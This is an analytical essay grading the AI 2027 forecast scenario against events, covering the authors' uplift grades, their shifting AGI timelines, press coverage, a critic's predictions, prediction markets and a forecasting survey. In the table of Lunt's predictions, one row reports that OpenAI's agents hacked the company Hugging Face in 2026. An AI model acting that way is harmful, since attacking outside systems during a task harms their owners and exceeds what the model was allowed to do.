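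The review doesn't grade benchmark scores, revenue, computing power or uplift. Its parallels are mostly about how companies and governments behave once AI becomes dangerous, so it cannot show whether AI is improving as fast as the scenario requires.

### What a one-year change is worth

The clearest verdict in FutureSearch's April 2026 review is the change in the reviewer's own forecast for the Superhuman Coder, from 2032 to 2031. This shortened the expected wait from about six years to about five and brought the forecast closer to AI 2027's date of March 2027, which the reviewer still thought unlikely.

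Even this number is less precise than it looks, because the original timelines forecast gives FutureSearch's median as 2033, while the review starts from 2032. That one-year gap is as large as the change the review reports. The two figures may describe different people's views, since the reviewer writes of "my forecast" and Schwarz had said in October that his personal timeline was shorter than the firm's median.

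It is also unclear how much the parallels contributed. The reviewer mentions that METR's time horizon, which FutureSearch's forecast had relied on heavily, was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half, as estimated earlier. At constant rates, that would shorten the wait for any given time horizon by 27%. The time horizon data alone could therefore justify a larger change than the reviewer made, especially if the forecast kept the same allowance for slow experiments and other bottlenecks.

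### Second Thoughts: the number that matters most

Second Thoughts asked whether AI 2027 was coming true, focusing on speed. It objected that the authors' 65% grade is an average that hides the most important component, the uplift that AI gives to its own development. According to the review, the authors' estimates put uplift at only 17% of what they had predicted. The review said the 65% mainly reflected measures like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which aren't directly related to what AI can do in the real world. It made an exception for revenue, which it put at 80% of the prediction.

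The emphasis on uplift is right. In AI 2027, growth turns from steady to explosive because AIs speed up AI research, and building more data centres can't substitute for that. The AI Futures Project has since moved in the same direction. In August it added a forecasting method that starts from coding uplift, partly because its forecasters are much less uncertain about what level of uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder than about what time horizon does.

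The claim about what keeps the average at 65% is only half right. The scores in other categories were high enough to obscure a weak result for uplift, which scored 0.17x. Removing uplift from the five equally weighted categories raises the average to 77%. But SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark the authors singled out, scored 0.19x and lowered the average almost as much as uplift did.

### What the 17% means

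The reviewer's wording suggests that uplift was 17% of the predicted level, which can't be literally true. AI 2027 predicted that AI would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, and 17% of 1.5 is about 0.26. That would mean AI was slowing progress to about a quarter of its normal speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, both AI 2027 authors, replied under the post and described the 17% figure differently. Kokotajlo accepted that the grade was "only 17%" but warned readers against concluding that progress had been 17% as fast as expected. Lifland wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a grade of 0.83x. He added that his comment made the same point as Kokotajlo's, so he doesn't seem to have noticed the conflict.

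The caption on the AI Futures Project's chart of grades defines each number as a pace, so 17% means 0.17x. The authors also describe late-2025 uplift as similar to their original starting estimate, which supports this reading. At 0.17x, nine months of real time produce 1.5 months of scenario progress, which is near the start of the nine-month stretch. At 0.83x, they would produce 7.5 months, which is near the end.

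The table can also be used to check the headline average, which the authors published as a range of 58–66%. It uses their grades for SWE-bench Verified (0.19x) and for revenue and valuation together (0.80x), and assumes that compute was exactly on pace and that the five subjects count equally.

| Uplift grade | Time-horizon grade | Mean of the five | Median of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17x | 0.66x | 56% | 66% |
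| 0.17x | 1.04x | 64% | 80% |
| 0.83x | 0.66x | 70% | 80% |
| 0.83x | 1.04x | 77% | 83% |

Only the first row comes close to the published range on both measures, and a compute grade slightly above 1x would close the remaining gap. Lifland's "17% slower" gives averages that are too high in every case, so he most likely meant that progress ran at 17% of the expected pace. This is an inference from the published grades, and the question isn't settled while the two authors' comments conflict.

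### A low starting level or a slow rise

Kokotajlo's main defence was that correcting the overestimate for early 2025 shifted the whole uplift curve down but left its slope about as expected. The grade still compares reality with the original curve, which Kokotajlo thought was "pretty harsh" on the authors. Lifland agreed with the explanation and apologised that the method hadn't made it clear.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a forecast has uplift starting at 1.30x in April 2025 and rising by 0.02 a month, so that it reaches 1.48x by the end of the year. Reality could fall short of it in two ways:

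| | April 2025 | End of 2025 | Rise per month | Pace grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1.30x | 1.48x | 0.020 | |
| Lower start, same slope | 1.15x | 1.33x | 0.020 | 0.17x |
| Same start, slower slope | 1.30x | 1.33x | 0.003 | 0.17x |

Both cases get the same grade because the actual level at the end of the year is 1.33x, which the forecast had reached after a month and a half. But if the rise continues in a straight line, the first case reaches every level 7.5 months late. The second takes six times as long as the forecast, so it would reach the forecast's March 2027 level in late 2036.

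Uplift probably won't rise in a straight line, but the same reasoning holds if it grows exponentially. If the amount above 1x doubles at a fixed rate, starting with half as much delays every milestone by exactly one doubling time.

The authors' explanation is plausible, but starting too high was itself an error, and arguably an embarrassing one, since it concerned the state of AI in the month they published. Lifland also accepted that revising the starting point was a relevant change of mind, though "of a different shape" from revising the rate.

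The claim that the slope was as expected also depends on the authors' estimates for the start and end of 2025, which Lifland calls educated guesses. One reader on the AI Futures Project blog thought that uplift was probably being underestimated, and pointed out that real data points were extremely rare and that reported speed-ups for one new model ranged from 30% to 700%. An author replied that uplift had clearly risen significantly in 2025 but that its absolute level was very uncertain. Anthropic's staff survey found a median coding uplift of 2x, but Lifland and Kokotajlo note that this implies a much lower figure for AI research as a whole. With data this poor, neither the authors nor their critics can show whether the slope matched the forecast.

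### Corrections and the remaining disagreement

The reviewer thanked both authors and added two corrections to the post, each marked "EDIT". The reviewer also said that, in hindsight, the authors should have had a chance to comment before publication. The reviewer had decided to frame the piece around AI 2027 only very late in the writing, so it was not designed as a grading exercise.

The authors had objected to more than the 17% figure. The review cited one of them, Kokotajlo, as admitting that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared, but he was talking about *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. AI 2027 depicts little propaganda by mid-2026. The 80% figure for revenue was an average of revenue and valuation, and revenue alone was ahead of the forecast. Anyone quoting the review should use the corrected text.

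Kokotajlo argued that revenue is directly related to real-world capability, so running ahead on revenue should matter to a reviewer who cares about the real world. The reviewer replied that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology but lower than models with such high benchmark scores should be able to earn. These positions are compatible, because AI 2027 did well at predicting revenue, while the reviewer is comparing revenue with what the benchmarks imply. That gap could come from slow adoption by businesses or from benchmarks that overstate ability.

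The most useful part of the exchange is about what early successes can prove. The reviewer contrasted an "explosive" view of AI with an "it's complicated" view and wrote that their predictions don't diverge until strong AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Lifland objected that this would leave no evidence to weigh before then, although the review itself tried to weigh some. The reviewer changed the sentence to say that the views don't diverge "much". A commenter then argued, much as the LessWrong sceptics had, that correctly predicting ordinary progress until early 2027 doesn't imply that the massive discontinuity predicted after it will happen. The reviewer held a similar view.

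The underlying disagreement is about what happens after AI can do the coding. Lifland thinks everyone agrees that fully automating AI research also requires other skills. Some people expect AIs that can code to help automate those skills quickly, or expect coding ability to carry over to most of them. Others think that judgement about which experiments to run will remain a bottleneck. Researchers can tell which position is right by measuring uplift across all of AI research, but not from better coding benchmarks.

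METR's November assessment of Anthropic was the first such measurement to change the authors' forecasts substantially. They placed it about five months ahead of the scenario. By the reviewer's own standard, that counts in AI 2027's favour if the redacted evidence holds up. The result also doesn't fit a curve with the expected slope and a lower start, which would still have been behind the scenario. Either uplift rose much faster in 2026 than the scenario depicted, or the authors' estimate for late 2025 was too low and the 17% was too harsh for a reason that neither they nor their critics had identified.

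## Telling a revised timeline from a failed prediction

In late 2025 and early 2026, a prominent critic and several newspapers reported that AI 2027 was running late, citing its authors' new, later forecasts for powerful AI. The authors had not yet graded any of the scenario's claims, and all of those claims could have come true on time even though the forecasts had changed.

Graders compare a forecast with what happened, but forecasters can change their median estimate when nothing in the world has changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland repeatedly moved theirs earlier and later, sometimes because they had learned something about AI and sometimes because they had rebuilt their model or changed their minds about what a milestone requires.

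A forecaster's median date can move later even if their views stay the same. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that an event will happen within a year, and the year passes without it. Half of the remaining 80% is 40%, so the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a 60% chance. The forecaster has postponed the date without making a mistake. But the effect is small when the chance of an early arrival was small. If that chance was 5%, the new median is where the old forecast reached 52.5%, so the revisions in 2025 need another explanation.

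### How the medians moved

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published a history of their forecasts, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, on 27 January 2026. It mainly tracks their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table also includes their two later updates.

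| When | Forecaster | Median | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI 2028 | Moved from 2027 in February, mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's work on timelines |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman Coder 2030; AGI 2031 | Two models gave 2027 and 2028 for the coder, but he allowed for errors in them |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI around 2030 | Progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario |
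| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder late 2029; AGI December 2030 | Mostly deferred to the new model |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder early 2032; AGI January 2035 | The new model, with an allowance for its mistakes |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder mid-2028; AGI mid-2029 | Time horizons growing faster; a lower requirement for the Automated Coder |
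| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder mid-2030; AGI mid-2033 | Time horizons growing faster |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder November 2027; AGI November 2028 | New methods based on uplift and revenue, and one month for the AI 2027 grade |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder January 2030 | The same new methods, with an allowance for model errors and scarce data |

The April 2026 dates for AGI are approximate, because the authors said only that those medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's August date for AGI comes from a reader on the AI Futures Project blog who had looked through his forecast page.

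Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's moved about three and a half. By August, Kokotajlo's median was within about five months of his original estimate. Lifland's date for the Automated Coder was close to his original date for the Superhuman Coder. Because the Superhuman Coder is a stronger milestone, he was still somewhat more cautious than he had been at the start.

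Both men had moved their medians much further in the other direction before AI 2027 came out. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

Small changes in this history mean little because it combines forecasts of different events. For example, the forecast from 2020 was for a "point of no return", the one from 2023 was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs, and the one from April 2025 was for an intelligence explosion. When a forecaster gave only a year, Lifland plotted the middle of it. The reader who looked through the August forecast also noticed that Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher came a month after his median for AGI, although the researcher should come first.

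### Why they moved

The largest revision came mostly from changes to the model. With median settings, the April 2025 model predicted the Superhuman Coder in 2027 or 2028, and the December 2025 model in 2032. The AI Futures Project attributed the difference mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and said this had changed its views more than new evidence had. The model conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that the Automated Coder was at most five years away, but he decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model.

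That is a fair criticism of the April 2025 forecast, since the authors had come to think its method was poor. But it doesn't show whether events in 2025 were happening as fast as in the scenario.

They also switched from the Superhuman Coder milestone to the weaker Automated Coder. One of them said in the comments on the January clarification that the new milestone seemed more appropriate. Lifland's median moved from 2030 for the Superhuman Coder to 2032 for the Automated Coder. A weaker milestone should arrive earlier, so comparing forecasts for the same milestone would show a longer delay.

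The April 2026 reversal had more to do with evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* cites new measurements of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's revised task suite. Both forecasters had thought that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now thought they were doubling every four months and Lifland every 4.5. Claude Code had also reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

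But Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. His median moved by about a year and a half, so the lower requirement could account for over a third of the change. Lifland's median moved at least as far, and the authors attribute the lower requirement to Kokotajlo alone, so a reversal of that size didn't depend on it.

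The authors had also said in advance what would change their minds. In the discussion of the April update, one of them said that a clear trend in coding uplift would be better evidence than METR's time horizons. The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic provided related evidence about AI research as a whole, and they moved their forecasts earlier again in response.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which only some of its authors had assumed before. Ruling out a deliberate slowdown tends to make a forecast earlier, so part of the change between April and August may come from this assumption.

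A revised forecast can seem to move earlier or later depending on the statistic used. According to the reader who examined Kokotajlo's August forecast, his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028 and his chance of AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%, but his median had moved about eight months earlier. This can happen when a forecaster assigns less probability to very long delays and slightly less to the near term.

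Judgement also explains much of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's timelines. On the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland guessed that one of the largest differences came down to "vibes". In his account, Kokotajlo extrapolated recent progress in coding agents to 2027 or perhaps 2028, and Lifland to a later date.

### "Officially postponed"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, responded to Kokotajlo's late-2025 revision in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, and added that it was not coming during President Trump's second term. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled.

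Marcus was right that progress was slower than in the scenario. Kokotajlo had said so himself, and the authors' February 2026 grading put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. But Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when he published, so he had moved it by about two years, not three.

The claim about the decade was true only briefly. When Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, he thought AGI was slightly more likely than not to arrive after 2029. By April his median was mid-2029, and by August it was November 2028, two months before Trump's term ends, which made AGI during that term about as likely as not if nobody slowed development down. Marcus may still be right about AGI, because a forecaster's change of mind can't settle the question. But if a later median "officially" postponed the scenario, an earlier median should have brought it forward again, and so should FutureSearch's slightly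 earlier forecast in April 2026. Neither the scenario's text nor the events of 2025 changed between these forecasts.

Marcus had proposed a better test in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, soon after the forecast was published. He picked out the claim that by late 2025 an AI would be "great" at helping with AI research. He thought there was only a small chance of reliable agents that truly advanced AI research by then, and said that everything later in the scenario would be delayed if they didn't arrive. The authors' own grades support him for 2025, since they put uplift at only 17% of the predicted pace. His expectation that the scenario would be wrong by years, if not decades, was less convincing, because METR's November assessment suggested that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic within a year.

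He also judged the scenario by a standard that almost any detailed story would fail. He imagined eight necessary steps, each with an independent 5% chance, and calculated a probability of about 4 in 100 billion that all eight would happen. Failing the whole scenario over one missed step doesn't help a reader decide whether AI is progressing at 20% or 90% of the depicted speed.

In January the general press reported the delay. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories, and the Washington Post also covered the change. In one version, the forecast for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and superintelligence might come in 2034.

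Lifland and colleagues objected to three things:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident that a milestone would arrive in 2027.
- Four of the papers compared the authors' most likely year in 2025 with the new model's output at median settings. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- Those same four papers treated the default forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, but it used Lifland's settings.

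Together these errors made the change look much larger than it was. Comparing 2027 with 2032 gives a delay of about five years. Roughly one of those years is the gap between Kokotajlo's most likely year and his median at publication, and a little over two are the gap between his forecast and Lifland's. That leaves under two years of actual change in Kokotajlo's view of when coding would be automated.

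The authors accepted part of the blame, admitting that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default and wrote to the publications' contact addresses. One author told a reader in the comments on the post by Lifland and colleagues that only one publication replied, and that it denied anything in its article was wrong.

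The critics have a stronger case about how people received the scenario. Vice President Vance said he had read it, and many readers took the year in its title as a prediction. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, compares the scenario to someone who says they are "highly uncertain" when they will die but predicts the time to the second, on a particular Thursday in January 2073. The precise date gives an impression of certainty despite the caveat. Lunt also worries that if the scenario's events haven't happened by 2028, people will dismiss warnings about AI.

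The title was also close to a sincere forecast. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027 when the team finished its draft in December 2024, and he later confirmed on a forum that he had thought the timeline was that short. He said a footnote on the front page had disclosed the longer medians at launch, months before the more prominent note of November 2025. Few readers will have given the footnote as much weight as the title, though. Even in August 2026, Lifland told AXRP that people could debate whether the scenario's timeline represented a median or a most likely outcome.

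Anyone who made plans around 2027 had good reason to care when the authors moved their dates. Marcus went further and argued that the United States had built its national policy around the idea that AGI was imminent. He named no decision that would have been different if the scenario had been titled AI 2030, so his view that it influenced policy is mostly an impression.

### Predictions made in advance

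Lunt, a programmer who thought AI 2027 was "way off", published a list of predictions for the end of 2027, which is useful for a future grader. Lunt accepted the compute forecast as basically reasonable, which fits the authors' finding that compute was mostly on pace, but disagreed about what the compute would produce.

Lunt expected large language models to plateau because they are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, and bad at the "deep" thinking that makes new connections. Part of the argument was that GPT-3 has 96 layers but is 49,152 units wide at its widest, so it can do few steps in sequence for each word fragment it produces. One reader replied that the human brain has a similar limit, since a conscious reaction takes about 200 milliseconds and a neuron takes about one millisecond to affect its neighbours, which allows at most about 200 steps. Lunt acknowledged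 relying on intuition from using the models for real coding work.

| Lunt's prediction for the end of 2027 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is not meaningfully improving itself | Probably already wrong at Anthropic, if METR's partly redacted assessment holds up |
| AI doesn't outperform most AI researchers or coders | Open |
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing | Not so far |
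| Nothing particularly scary happens | Arguable, since OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 |
| AI improves Lunt's own productivity by less than 25% | Only Lunt can report this |
| Models still reason in text | Open; AI 2027 has them stop in March 2027 |
| AI can't produce a game of 2025 quality in a month | Open; AI 2027 has this happen by July 2027 |
| Chinese spies don't steal a model, and the president doesn't seriously discuss nationalising AI | Open |

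Most of these predict that something won't happen, so events can prove them wrong early but can't prove them right before the deadline. In 2026, Lunt's misses can already be counted, but it is too early to count hits. There is some evidence against Lunt's prediction on researchers and coders. In the August update, Halstead cited preliminary results that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, on tasks with verifiable answers. Those results cover one skill on one kind of task, so the prediction remains open.

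Several items also need a resolution rule. "Meaningfully" and "particularly scary" leave plenty of room for argument. Lunt also excluded scientific breakthroughs that AI makes "by accident", and a defender could stretch that exclusion to cover an inconvenient discovery.

An AI 2027 author replied that he agreed with most of the list as a median case. He disagreed with the prediction that AI still wouldn't tell novel, funny jokes, because he thought it might already be able to, and he had doubts about the prediction on clever prose. He accepted that AI wouldn't produce great business ideas or important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. He also disagreed, without much confidence, that people would broadly acknowledge a plateau. In another reply, a team member said the scenario's date for models that reason without text came from asking friends at AI companies in 2023 and 2024, who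 had said it was "a few years away". The team member wasn't confident that it would happen in 2027.

These replies limit what Lunt's list can show. If the author gave most of the items better than even odds, those items could all come true without favouring Lunt's view over his. The most informative items are the ones they disagreed about, especially the plateau, which is also Lunt's main reason for predicting the rest. In another reply, a member of the team said that everyone on it already expected timelines longer than 2027, and asked by what date Lunt thought there was a 50% chance of a Superhuman Coder. Lunt's list gives no such date and no probabilities, so a grader can count its hits and misses but can't tell how confident Lunt was in any of the items.

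## What prediction markets, question series and surveys can grade

Lunt's list has a deadline but no probabilities. Prediction markets and forecasting sites give each question a probability and name somebody who will settle it. A market price of 70% is the traders' forecast, and it can move because of news, a change in the rules or a single bet. A question can grade a claim only after somebody resolves it by ruling, under its criteria, whether the event happened. Even then, the result applies to the question as written, which may have a different deadline or a stricter test than AI 2027 does.

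Manifold's question *Large anti-AI protest in a Western country by EOY2025?* required at least 10,000 participants and resolved No. AI 2027 puts its protest of 10,000 people in late 2026, so the scenario also implied No for 2025, and the result is not evidence for or against it.

### The Metaculus series

Metaculus is a website where people enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. It launched a series of questions about AI 2027 in June 2025, two months after the scenario came out. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025), the announcement on LessWrong, presented the series as a way to evaluate the scenario's claims through milestones in AI capabilities, the race between the US and China, and government oversight. The scenario's authors gave input on the questions, and the announcement invited readers to suggest more.

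By July 2026 Metaculus counted 16 questions in the series, but its public index gives only that total. Two questions that opened on 11 June 2025, the day before the announcement, probably belong to it, going by their date and subject:

- Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any takeover of a company or project before 2029. In November 2025 its 82 forecasters put the chance at 20%. Metaculus plans to resolve it at the end of 2028.
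- Metaculus' *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025) asks how much of the world's AI compute the largest single holder will have on 1 January 2028. Its 85 forecasters estimated 25.4%. Resolution is due in July 2028.

Neither question can grade AI 2027 before 2028, unless a takeover comes sooner, and both fit the scenario only loosely. The scenario's crisis happens in 2027, so a takeover in late 2028 would count as a Yes despite being about a year late. The largest holder of compute could be a cloud company that rents its chips to several AI developers, in which case readers would learn little from the answer about a company like OpenBrain.

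Other Metaculus questions on the same subjects have the same distant dates. In October 2025, 122 forecasters expected the US to hold 64.4% of AI computing performance on 1 January 2028, according to the list beside will_aldred and elifland's *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment* (2023). Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) opened in September 2025 and had no forecasts a month later.

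A question can also close without a result. Metaculus' *Date AIs Capable of Developing AI Software* had two branches, one if the US restricted compute before 2026 and one if it didn't. Metaculus ruled that no restriction had happened and annulled the first branch, so its forecast of July 2028 can't be graded. The forecast on the second branch was 10 April 2027, weeks after AI 2027's date for the Superhuman Coder. This is at most weak support for the scenario, because the forecast came from 12 people and concerns a differently worded milestone.

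Even if Metaculus resolved all 16 questions, the results wouldn't measure anyone's accuracy very precisely. Suppose a forecaster gives 16 unrelated events a 70% chance each. About 11 should happen if the forecaster is right, and about 10 if the real chance is 60%. Luck alone typically moves the count by about two, so 16 results are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a somewhat overconfident one. A grader would need roughly 140 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Questions about one scenario are also related, because a single government decision could settle several of them.

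The three themes in the announcement don't obviously cover revenue, company valuations, the job market or public attention, which are the subjects of many of the claims due by the end of 2026. For now the Metaculus questions mostly record what people expected from the later chapters.

### The Manifold market

Manifold's market on which AI 2027 predictions will be right by late 2026 covers the period that graders can check. It has five options, each a separate yes-or-no question:

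| Option | 13 October 2025 | 23 February 2026 | 7 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain earns $45 billion in 2026 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| The mainstream narrative shifts | 67% | 65% | 62% |
| AIs can do everything a computer science degree teaches | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| A public model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025 | 57% | 28% | 28% |
| China nationalises AI research | 13% | 9% | 9% |
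| Number of traders | 44 | 60 | 61 |

The prices add up to the number of options that traders expected to come true, so their sum is a forecast of a status tally. The sum fell from about 2.5 of the five options in October to 2.2 in March, mostly because the price of the training-compute option fell.

The market is very thinly traded. By March, trading across all five options totalled about 5,600 units of Manifold's play money, less than the combined sign-up bonuses of six new accounts. Between 23 February and 7 March, one new trader arrived and the price of the narrative option fell three points. With so little money at stake, few people have a reason to correct a price they think is wrong, and a stable price may only mean that nobody is trading.

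The revenue option illustrates this. Its probability on Manifold was 70% on 13 October, when the rules didn't specify whether $45 billion meant the year's total or an annualised rate in December. Nine days later the market's creator chose the total, after rereading the scenario and asking three chatbots, which all agreed. The total is harder for a growing company to reach, yet the price in February was still 70%. Traders may have assumed the total all along, or good revenue news may have offset the ruling.

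The ruling makes the option possible to calculate. If the leading company began 2026 at OpenAI's annualised revenue of $20 billion and grew smoothly, it would have to reach roughly $85 billion by December, about 4.3 times as much, for the year's total to be $45 billion. At fivefold growth, the low end of what the AI 2027 authors assumed in August, the total would be about $50 billion. On those figures, the March price was too low.

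When a trader asked why the computer science claim wasn't already true, the creator answered that it would need an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. This differs from the scenario's claim because engineers do many things that no degree teaches, so the option could resolve No even if AI 2027's statement were accurate. The narrative option has no rule beyond the scenario's own words.

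The creator also deliberately left out some claims. One was whether OpenAI has a secret model that helps its research, which nobody outside could resolve. Others were figures for data-centre spending and power, which seemed hard to assess. These exclusions are reasonable, but they remove the uplift claim, on which the whole story depends, and most of the compute claims, on which the authors later scored well. Because the market includes only questions that a volunteer can settle, it is a biased sample of the scenario.

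A second market, Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans*, was at 32% on 1 July 2025, with 35 traders. It is based on the coding bar in the scenario's side panel for January 2027. Under the original rule, the market would resolve No if a person could do even one economically valuable coding task that an AI couldn't. On 12 April 2025 the creator changed the test to whether an AI agent can replace any human developer in all technical work except AI research, and a trader objected that the first version had implied something else. The market settles on 1 February 2027, but AI 2027 dates the Superhuman Coder to March, so a No would be consistent with the scenario's main milestone.

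The comments on that market give two more reasons to distrust its price. A purchase of 10 units, 1% of a new account's balance, moved the price from 39% to 45%. Another trader bet on No because a Yes would mean that "we are doomed". Winnings are worthless after a catastrophe, so traders have a reason to bet against one however likely they think it is.

### The 10²⁷ FLOP option after its deadline

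The option on a public model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP had a deadline of 31 December 2025. As the date approached, the creator said research into the answer would begin and asked traders for evidence on both sides. On 7 March 2026, more than two months after the deadline, the option was still open at 28%.

By then it was already settled whether such a model had been public by the end of 2025, so the 28% was a forecast of the creator's ruling. That can differ a lot from the probability that the model existed. If traders thought it 60% likely that the model existed, but expected the creator to find convincing proof of an existing model only half the time and otherwise rule No, the correct price would be 30%. A reader who took 28% to mean that traders thought the model probably didn't exist would then be wrong.

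The creator of the Manifold market had no good way to settle it, because outsiders have no reliable figures for training compute. The people most likely to send evidence were also traders with a stake in the answer. The fall from 57% to 28% is weak evidence that the scenario was wrong, because it might only reflect the lack of published compute figures.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* uses the same threshold and ranks the evidence in advance, with developers' statements first and estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI second. If neither is available, the question's team consults experts and other AI research organisations. Traders therefore know whose estimate will count, and the question can't stay open because its creator is unsure how to decide, although the ranking doesn't make the estimates better.

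Its deadline is 1 June 2027, though, 17 months after the one on Manifold. AI 2027 had the model finished by month 9 of the scenario, and 1 June 2027 is month 26. A Yes on that date would mean this prediction came true at about 0.35x the scenario's pace.

### The AI Digest survey

A survey that asks many people the same questions and then compares their answers with the outcomes avoids some of these problems. AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, ran one in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the analysis, which it wrote with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

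AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through X and its newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The respondents therefore resemble AI 2027's own audience, although they included experienced forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th.

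The table compares their median forecasts with AI 2027's. For RE-Bench and Cybench, AI 2027's figures lie on a straight line between the April 2025 score and the score it predicted for the end of April 2026. The Cybench line starts from the survey's 35%, and a higher April 2025 score would raise AI 2027's figure. For OSWorld, the line runs between the scenario's predictions of 65% at the end of August 2025 and 80% at the end of April 2026.

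| Measure, end of 2025 | Survey median | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | About 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 85%, due by August | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | About 70% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 40% | No forecast | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue | $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $18 billion for OpenBrain alone | $30.4 billion together, of which OpenAI about $20 billion |

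The survey's forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for everything else in the table, though only barely for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Epoch AI calls the SWE-bench overshoot slightly puzzling. The models it had tested collectively solved 87% of the problems, so the benchmark's flaws probably didn't hold scores near 80%. Some respondents underestimated Cybench because they expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny.

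The largest miss was revenue, which came in at almost twice the forecast. This was partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which closes less than a quarter of the gap. Actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

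The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the model autonomy level would do the same, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

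The Brier score, a common way to grade such probabilities, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The three forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to call the respondents bad forecasters. But the 0.49 matters for AI 2027, because most respondents didn't expect the biological danger that the scenario attributes to Agent-1. The scenario's claim was bolder than it may seem in hindsight, although a change of risk level only records OpenAI's decision.

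Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of the 906 valid ranges contained it, close to the ideal 80%. The share varied by subject, with 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified containing the result but only 58% of those for revenue. AI 2027 gave no ranges for its benchmark scores, so nobody can run this check on it.

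Resolved questions have measurement problems too. After publishing its analysis, Epoch changed the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, the starting score came from OpenAI's internal test and the final one from Epoch's, which often gives somewhat lower scores.

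### Why a scorecard needs a baseline

A list of correct predictions doesn't show how good a forecaster is unless readers can compare it with what informed people already expected. AI 2027 was about right on RE-Bench, but so was the survey, so that result is little evidence of unusual skill. On SWE-bench Verified, a straight line through the survey's forecast, from 71.7% to 88%, reaches 85% in late October. AI 2027 forecast 85% by August. The score stayed below 85% all year, so AI 2027 did worse than the survey.

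AI 2027 did much better on revenue. It forecast $18 billion for one company, which was 10% too low. The survey's median forecast for three companies combined was lower than that, and 47% too low. AI 2027's authors gave revenue a pace only slightly above 1x, which makes the forecast look like a routine success. Compared with what others expected, it was probably their best numerical forecast for 2025.

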